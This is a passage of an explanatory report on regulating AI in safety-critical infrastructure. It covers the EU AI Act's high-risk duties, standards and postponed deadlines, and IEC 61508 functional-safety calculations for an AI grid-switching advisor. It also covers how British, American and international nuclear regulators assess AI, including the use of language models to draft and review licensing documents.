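Products that already had their own EU safety laws, listed in the Act's Annex I, follow a different procedure. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product for which one of these laws requires an outside assessment. For example, the maker of a gas boiler already needs a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a government, to examine the design. If the boiler uses AI to detect that its flame has gone out, the examination must also cover the Act's AI requirements. An AI system that monitors pressure in a whole city's gas network would not need an outside check, a difference that reflects the history of EU product law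 more than the size of the danger.

Some product laws let a maker skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. The amendment keeps this option for products with high-risk AI only if the maker also follows harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements, so the option is of little use until those exist.

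Annex I also lists a second group of laws, which cover aviation, railways, cars and, since July 2026, machinery. Few of the Act's provisions apply directly to these products. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector. EASA's proposals are meant to do this for aviation. For machinery, the Commission must add AI requirements to the existing law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

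### Turning duties into tests

The EU usually uses harmonised standards to specify how to meet general legal duties. The European Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee drafts it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews the text and cites it in the Official Journal only if it reflects the law accurately. A system that meets the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, but only for the duties that the standard covers.

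A good standard on accuracy could require the detector's maker to define what counts as a missed drone, test at stated distances and in stated weather, and report the uncertainty in the result. An inspector could then repeat the test. The standard probably could not limit how many drones the detector may miss, because it also has to cover software that screens job applicants. A group that knows power stations would have to set that limit.

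One standard, EN 18286, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in support of the Act. It covers quality management systems and became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything" is an exaggeration. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard concerns the company, not the product. The standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity bear more directly on whether a detector works, but they were not yet out when EN 18286 was published in July, and no citation of a second standard appears to have been made public since.

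The standards are well behind schedule. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026. The committee began drafting while legislators were still changing the Act's text. It also could not simply adopt international standards, because many existing AI standards deal with risks to the organisation that uses them. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, calls for standards that deal with risks to people and apply to products.

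CEN and CENELEC normally put a draft through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. In October 2025 they decided to skip the vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the enquiry will go into each standard's next version. The change saves time, but a flaw reported during the enquiry could remain in the first version that companies use.

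The process has also drawn criticism for secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 November that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had raised the matter with the Commission. The concern is reasonable, because the experts who write the standards decide much of what the Act means in practice.

### The postponed dates

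The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed them because the standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as the power station's drone detector | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under Annex I, such as the boiler's flame detector | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

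The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells its first detector in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

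The exemption may discourage improvement, because a supplier that retrains an old model to recognise new drones could lose it if the change is significant, but would keep it by letting the model become outdated. The amendment does not specify whether new weights in an unchanged network count as a change of design. The Commission should settle this before the first deadline.

### The functional-safety route

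Infrastructure engineers could already assess the risk from a control system before the AI Act. The standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a valve closing when pressure rises too high. Under the standard, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) that limits how often the function may fail.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
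|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware faults. For software, the standard recommends development and testing methods that become stricter with each level, much as DO-178C does. It also calls for assessors to be more independent as the level rises, from another person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. In this respect IEC 61508 can be stricter than the AI Act, though it binds a company only if a regulator or contract requires it.

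The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers machine learning. It mentions AI as a way to correct software faults, and recommends against this at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is an attempt to fill this gap by classifying AI in two ways.

The first classification is by use. At one extreme, the AI makes decisions within the safety function, such as detecting a person near a machine and stopping the machine. At the other, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function so that the AI cannot affect it. In between are AI tools that engineers use during development, and AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.

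The second classification is by technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can assess with existing functional-safety standards, such as a very small model whose behaviour they can analyse completely. Class II needs additional methods, such as the data checks and monitors that aviation engineers are developing. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. A designer can move a Class III model out of the safety function and back it up with a conventional device.

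The report gives advice and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements. The successor could give infrastructure companies more specific tests for AI in safety functions than the Act's general duties do.

### An AI that proposes switching actions on a power grid

Suppose a grid company installs a model that proposes switching actions, such as opening a circuit breaker to move current away from a busy line. A human operator approves or rejects each proposal. A conventional protection relay on every line measures the current and disconnects the line if the current stays too high. Grid companies do not always assign integrity levels to their relays, but the calculation is still useful. The figures are invented.

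The model makes 10 proposals a day, or 3,650 a year. One in 10,000 would overload a line badly enough to endanger people nearby if nothing disconnected it. Operators reject nine out of ten of these. The relay then faces:

3,650 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.037 dangerous overloads a year

If the company accepts at most one such overload in 10,000 years that the relay fails to stop, the relay may fail with a probability of no more than:

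10⁻⁴ / 0.037 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻³

This is within SIL 2. If the operators start to approve everything after months of good proposals, the relay faces ten times as many overloads, and its permitted chance of failure falls to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. A relay that was good enough in the first month may then no longer be good enough, even though neither it nor the model has changed.

IEC 61508 also limits how far the company can rely on a good model. Unless engineers develop a control system to the standard's safety requirements, they must assume it fails dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Even if the supplier says its model makes a dangerous proposal only once in 270 years, the company cannot use that figure to justify a cheaper relay.

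The relay protects only against the danger it measures. If the model proposes to restore power to a line where a crew is working, the current could kill someone before the relay reacts. The company needs a separate interlock that keeps the line disconnected until the crew has signed off.

Relays can also make a bad switching decision worse. On 4 November 2006 the German company E.ON Netz changed the connections at a substation to relieve a heavily loaded line. Its staff were in a hurry and had not calculated the effect. The current rose instead, and a relay disconnected the line. The load moved to other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn, until the European grid had split into three parts and more than 15 million households had lost power. The relays had worked as designed, but each protected only its own line, regardless of the state of the whole grid.

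A better safeguard is a load-flow calculation, in which ordinary software works out the current on every line after a proposed action. The company could run one on each proposal before the operator sees it, and repeat it with each line removed in turn to check that the grid would survive one further failure. This resembles the monitors on the X-62A, and it works because the physics of a power grid is well understood. Testers could also use the calculation to check the model's proposals in 30,000 recorded or simulated grid situations. If none were dangerous, they could be 95% confident that the model's rate of dangerous proposals was below one in 10,000 in similar situations. They would still need accurate data. In 2006 the companies at either end of the first line had set different current limits, and E.ON Netz's staff did not take this into account.

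It is uncertain whether the Act covers this model. The supplier could compare it with the Commission's outage-warning system, which is one precaution among several, and point to the operator and the relay as other safeguards. A regulator could compare it with the system that supports decisions on load and stability. The regulator would have the better argument, because the 2006 blackout shows that a wrong switching action can cause widespread harm even when the relays work.

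### Costs, vagueness and self-assessment

Critics of self-assessment can point out that the maker of the grid model interprets the duties, runs the tests and judges the results. The maker also decides first whether its system is high-risk. Even for a use listed in Annex III, it may conclude that the system poses no significant risk, as long as it documents its reasons and registers the system. Outsiders will struggle to check that conclusion because infrastructure systems are listed in national registers rather than the EU's central one.

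Defenders can reply that a false declaration exposes the maker to fines, and that a grid company is an expert customer with its own reasons to avoid a blackout. Qualified outside bodies are also scarce. The EU cited delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment as one reason for the postponement, so requiring outside certificates for every water-pressure sensor would probably create a long queue. These replies are convincing for the sensor but much less so for a model that could cut off supply to a region. IEC 61508's approach, in which the assessor's independence increases with the danger, would be a sensible compromise, and a grid company can already write it into a contract.

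The complaint about vagueness resembles Levy and Perl's objection that the Act requires acceptable risk without quantifying it. A law that covers both exam marking and gas networks could hardly set failure rates, and standards are supposed to supply the detail. But the more specific standards planned in the amendment are for products covered by both the Act and an Annex I law. Electricity and water networks are not such products, so their operators may have to agree on thresholds among themselves or with their national regulators.

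Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. If that covers each design, a supplier that sells 100 copies would add about €240 to €400 to the price of each, which is trivial for grid software. The full cost would be a serious expense for a start-up that expects to sell only three copies. The amendment simplifies documentation and compliance with the quality management rules for smaller companies.

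In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. That is a little harsh, since the narrower definition of a safety component should spare some suppliers the duties altogether. But for infrastructure AI that remains high-risk, the technical duties are largely the same as before. The postponement also means the public will wait 16 months longer for protection from faulty systems. If the standards on accuracy and robustness are still missing in late 2027, suppliers will be in much the same position as in July 2026 and will have a good argument for another delay.

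## Nuclear regulators: AI in a licensed industry

Under the EU AI Act, most makers of infrastructure AI assess their own products. Nuclear law is stricter because, before running a plant, an operator must convince a regulator that the plant and any AI its safety depends on are safe. Nuclear regulators have little experience with neural networks, but they already limit how far an operator may rely on any computer.

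### How a nuclear licence works

In Britain, a company needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to run a nuclear plant. *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) explains that the licensee must show that its operations and equipment are safe and that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The licensee does this in a safety case, which ONR's specialists examine. The licence also controls changes to existing plant, so an operator that wants to add a neural network to a safety system must justify the change, and ONR can withhold permission. British law mostly sets goals and lets the operator choose the method, so no rule specifically forbids AI.

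America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has more detailed rules, but the applicant bears the burden of proof there too. In January 2022 it denied an application from Oklo, a start-up that wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. Oklo could still apply again.

### Defence in depth and the limit on computers

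Nuclear engineers assume that any single safeguard can fail, so they use several independent ones, an approach called defence in depth. To get out of a typical reactor, radioactive material would have to escape from the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. Other systems shut the reactor down and keep it cool. If the safeguards aren't independent, one event can disable several of them. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators.

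Software threatens this independence because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) advises inspectors that the lowest failure rate anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system is one in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴), where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. This limit rules out SIL 4, the strictest level in IEC 61508, for any one computer.

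To claim even a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the operator must show excellent development work, and a team independent of the suppliers must examine the finished system. Without a robust justification, inspectors should generally accept a claim of only about 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in ten demands. ONR would consider a better figure than 10⁻⁴ if software engineering improves, and the guide is due for review this month.

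An invented example shows how the limit affects a design. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, and the operator wants it to go uncontrolled no more than once in ten million years. A computer at the 10⁻⁴ limit is not enough, so the operator adds a second system, built without a computer, that fails once in 100 demands:

0.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ a year

If a neural network replaces the computer and is credited with only the default claim, the result is 0.1 × 0.3 × 10⁻² = 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or 3,000 times the target. The network might be much more reliable than the default claim, but the operator would have to prove it. By the 3/p rule, showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible in a realistic simulator.

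### How three regulators grade AI

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, ONR and the NRC grade uses of AI by how serious a failure could be and how autonomously the AI operates. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of a system does not bind the others. The examples for regions three and four below are the regulators' own.

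| | AI informs or assists a person | AI acts, with limited or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: tools that help design or maintain safety systems | Region four: control and protection of a reactor |
| **Failure has little or no effect** | Region one: searching archived reports | Region two: scheduling routine work on office equipment |

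In region three, someone can check the AI's output before using it, so the regulators want a robust way of checking. In region four, there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails.

The regulators suggest starting with existing nuclear software standards, such as IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2. These were not written for AI, so an operator would work out which parts apply, list the gaps, and find other ways to protect against the remaining risks. The regulators did not expect nuclear standards for AI in the near future. They also prefer the simplest technology that will do a job, which often counts against a neural network.

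The regulators acknowledge that no method exists to quantify how often an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. That makes a reliability claim anywhere near 10⁻⁴ hard to support. Plant safety therefore has to come mainly from safeguards around the AI, such as conventional limits on its outputs.

### Document search, fault prediction and reactor control

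Searching documents is the easiest of the three uses to accept. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for American plants, in August. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), AI tools have been offered at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors this year and accepted at most of them.

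A search tool belongs in region one if a mistake only wastes time, but in region three if a technician uses it to find out which valve to close before working on a cooling pump. Showing the original page beside the answer would make the answer easy to check, although the page could be out of date.

The *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, adds a useful test to the regulators' scheme, which is whether anyone would notice the failure. A search tool that gives a plausible answer from the wrong manual could mislead people for months, whereas a crash would just be a nuisance.

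Predicting equipment faults is harder to classify. Adelard lists it among the uses with minimal safety risk, which is reasonable if the predictions only prompt extra inspections. The three regulators describe a riskier case, in which AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. If such shutdowns double, the protection system is needed twice as often, so its expected failures per year also double, even though the system itself is unchanged. If the AI also decides when to service safety equipment, it belongs in region three or four.

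Reactor control belongs in region four, but the surrounding design can reduce reliance on the AI. Adelard suggests an AI function that can shut a reactor down, with a conventional system as backup. The AI might detect trouble early, and if it missed something, the conventional system would still act at its usual limits. False alarms would remain a problem because each one stops the plant. Shutdown also carries some risk, since the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. Adelard recommends trying systems with limited control before fully autonomous ones.

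### What British regulators tried with industry

ONR and the Environment Agency test ideas in "sandboxes", where regulators and operators work through a proposed design before anyone applies to use it. Their first, in 2023, covered a robotic glovebox (a sealed box for handling hazardous material) and using AI to judge whether structures are sound. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that the regulators found little established good practice to judge AI against.

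The second ran for seven months to March 2026, and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes it in much more detail. All the models were to learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, like those in the first issue of ED-324. For each use, the group drafted part of a safety case around three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

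Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed using AI to inspect radiographs, images that show flaws inside welds. One model would look for defects and a second would decide whether each defect was acceptable. A radiographer would review the films with serious defects but only a sample of the rest. The target is the industry's existing standard, a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. Detecting all 29 defects in a test of 29 separate defects would be enough, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Both models have to be right, so each needs to be right about 95% of the time if their errors are independent.

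Suppose that 100 of 10,000 radiographs show serious defects. A system that just meets the target will clear 10 of them, along with about 9,900 sound welds. A radiographer who checks 5% of the cleared films will find an average of 0.5 of the 10 missed defects. Sampling could reveal that a model had deteriorated badly, but other barriers have to protect against individual bad welds.

The team also trained and tested its models only on images with defects. This is understandable because real defects are scarce, but the test shows little about how often the system would reject a sound weld.

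Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites, proposed two uses of AI in handling waste. In one, AI would watch sludge fall, judge how runny it is, and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. The provisional target was to judge at least two out of every three drops correctly, but nobody had yet built the training data.

In the other, AI would pick out particular items from mixed waste, and a conventional gamma detector would then check their radioactivity. The current manual process has sent no waste to the wrong category, while the AI finds about 80% of the items it should. As ONR describes the design, the detector checks the items the AI has identified, so an item the AI misses could escape both checks. Passing all the waste through the detector would make the detector a more independent barrier. The project is worth the effort because Britain's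 Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million and keep workers away from radiation.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these designs would conflict with existing rules, which is encouraging but does not amount to approval. The regulators were discussing proposals, some at an early stage, and one of the project's aims was to accelerate the use of AI. ONR sensibly says a separate team would assess any real application.

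Nuclear operators need enough expertise to question a supplier's AI model, because they stay legally accountable for it. A model that moves to a new use needs a fresh assessment. Operators can start with strict controls and relax them as they measure the AI's errors, as long as the early system fails safely.

Adelard thinks the British nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases towards using AI. Adelard expects regulators to accept low-risk systems in the second phase and critical ones in the third, which could take up to ten years.

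### American and international guidance

In 2023 the NRC expected to receive licence applications involving AI within a few years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023). It then reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some points needed clarifying. But rules flexible enough to permit AI still require the applicant to prove that a particular system is safe, and don't specify how.

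The NRC's public account of its AI work, updated in November 2026, covers research, workshops and cooperation with other regulators, but lists no AI application that the agency has approved or refused. A joint project with French and German organisations concerns software that sorts written reports of plant events and leaves the final judgement to experts.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, which serves mostly richer countries, has run a trial assessment closer to plant operation. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

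The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments but does not license reactors. ONR describes the IAEA's guidance, NR-T-1.26, as a broad introduction to how AI is currently used, and to data, explanations and managing a model throughout its life. According to 2023 slides published by the NRC, the planned guidance was also meant to help people judge whether AI was fit for different levels of autonomy and safety significance. This spring, ONR was chairing work on a second IAEA document, on safety and security. It could bring regulators' expectations closer together, but each country would still decide for itself.

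### Pressure to license reactors faster

While regulators work out how to judge AI, AI companies are adding to the pressure on them to approve reactors quickly. *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), says these companies hope to get 5 to 50 gigawatts of nuclear power for their data centres by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so faster licensing alone could not meet that demand.

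In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts this deadline with seven years and $500 million for the NuScale reactor. The comparison is a little unfair because the NRC's formal technical review of NuScale took about three and a half years.

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC has since proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules. In October it finished a narrower rule that lets companies use evidence from reactors demonstrated by the Energy and War departments. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify differences in design, site and hazards that could affect safety, and must still meet the NRC's requirements. Reusing good test data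 is sensible and need not weaken the review.

Guerra and Khlaaf have broader objections. Regulators have long assumed that every dose of radiation adds some risk, and required companies to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both principles, arguing that they lack a sound scientific basis. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that nobody has a well-tested replacement. They also warn that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms whose electricity they want, which could create conflicts of interest.

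The AI Now Institute objects in *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* to the NRC having to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits, because both have reasons to want faster adoption of AI. The concern about independence is stronger than the complaint about speed. A deadline does little harm if officials can refuse an incomplete application, as they refused Oklo's, but it can do a lot if they fear the consequences of refusing. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended.

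The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency can become more efficient without losing its focus on safety, according to Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026). *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favours nuclear power, provides some support for this. It credits better management and parallel reviews with cutting up to eight months from construction permit schedules.

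Britain is having a similar argument. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) criticised a culture of "risk aversion irrespective of cost", and the government accepted all 47 recommendations in the taskforce's final report. NEI Magazine's *UK reforms nuclear regulation* reports that ONR has promised to remove unnecessary burdens while keeping safety standards rigorous.

### AI that writes or reviews licence documents

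Some officials and companies hope to save time by using language models for licensing paperwork. These models are not used in the plant itself, so the regulators' four regions do not cover them well, but they can affect which plants get built.

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that it had worked with Microsoft, the start-up Everstar and two national laboratories to successfully demonstrate AI tools for producing licensing documents. ExecutiveGov reports that the partners still planned to benchmark AI-written documents against the NRC's standards. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence that the tools could produce the documents than that the documents were good enough.

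The NRC uses AI too. Its deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said in June that AI was shortening reviews, and the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, puts the saving at months. The NRC also plans to use AI in acceptance reviews, which check whether an application is complete enough to examine. Acceptance reviews are a promising place to start because a person can easily confirm that a chapter is missing.

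Guerra and Khlaaf argue that writing a safety case is how engineers come to understand a plant, compare designs and explain why theirs is safe. A company that generates the text with AI could end up with a good document but staff who cannot defend it. They also fear that small errors could have catastrophic results, and that giving models sensitive nuclear data could help weapons spread. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting.

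The point about understanding is convincing, and it applies however accurate the models become. The case for a complete ban is weaker. The institute's evidence on accuracy includes research from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. An error in an application also has to get past the applicant's engineers, the regulator and the plant's other safeguards before it hurts anyone. But these checks are not independent if the applicant and the regulator use the same model, because it could miss the same wrong assumption in both drafting and review.

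Everstar's chief executive, Kevin Kong, says the company wants to speed up both regulatory review and commercial use. The NRC could test whether that is safe by planting serious errors in old applications and comparing reviewers who use AI with those who do not.
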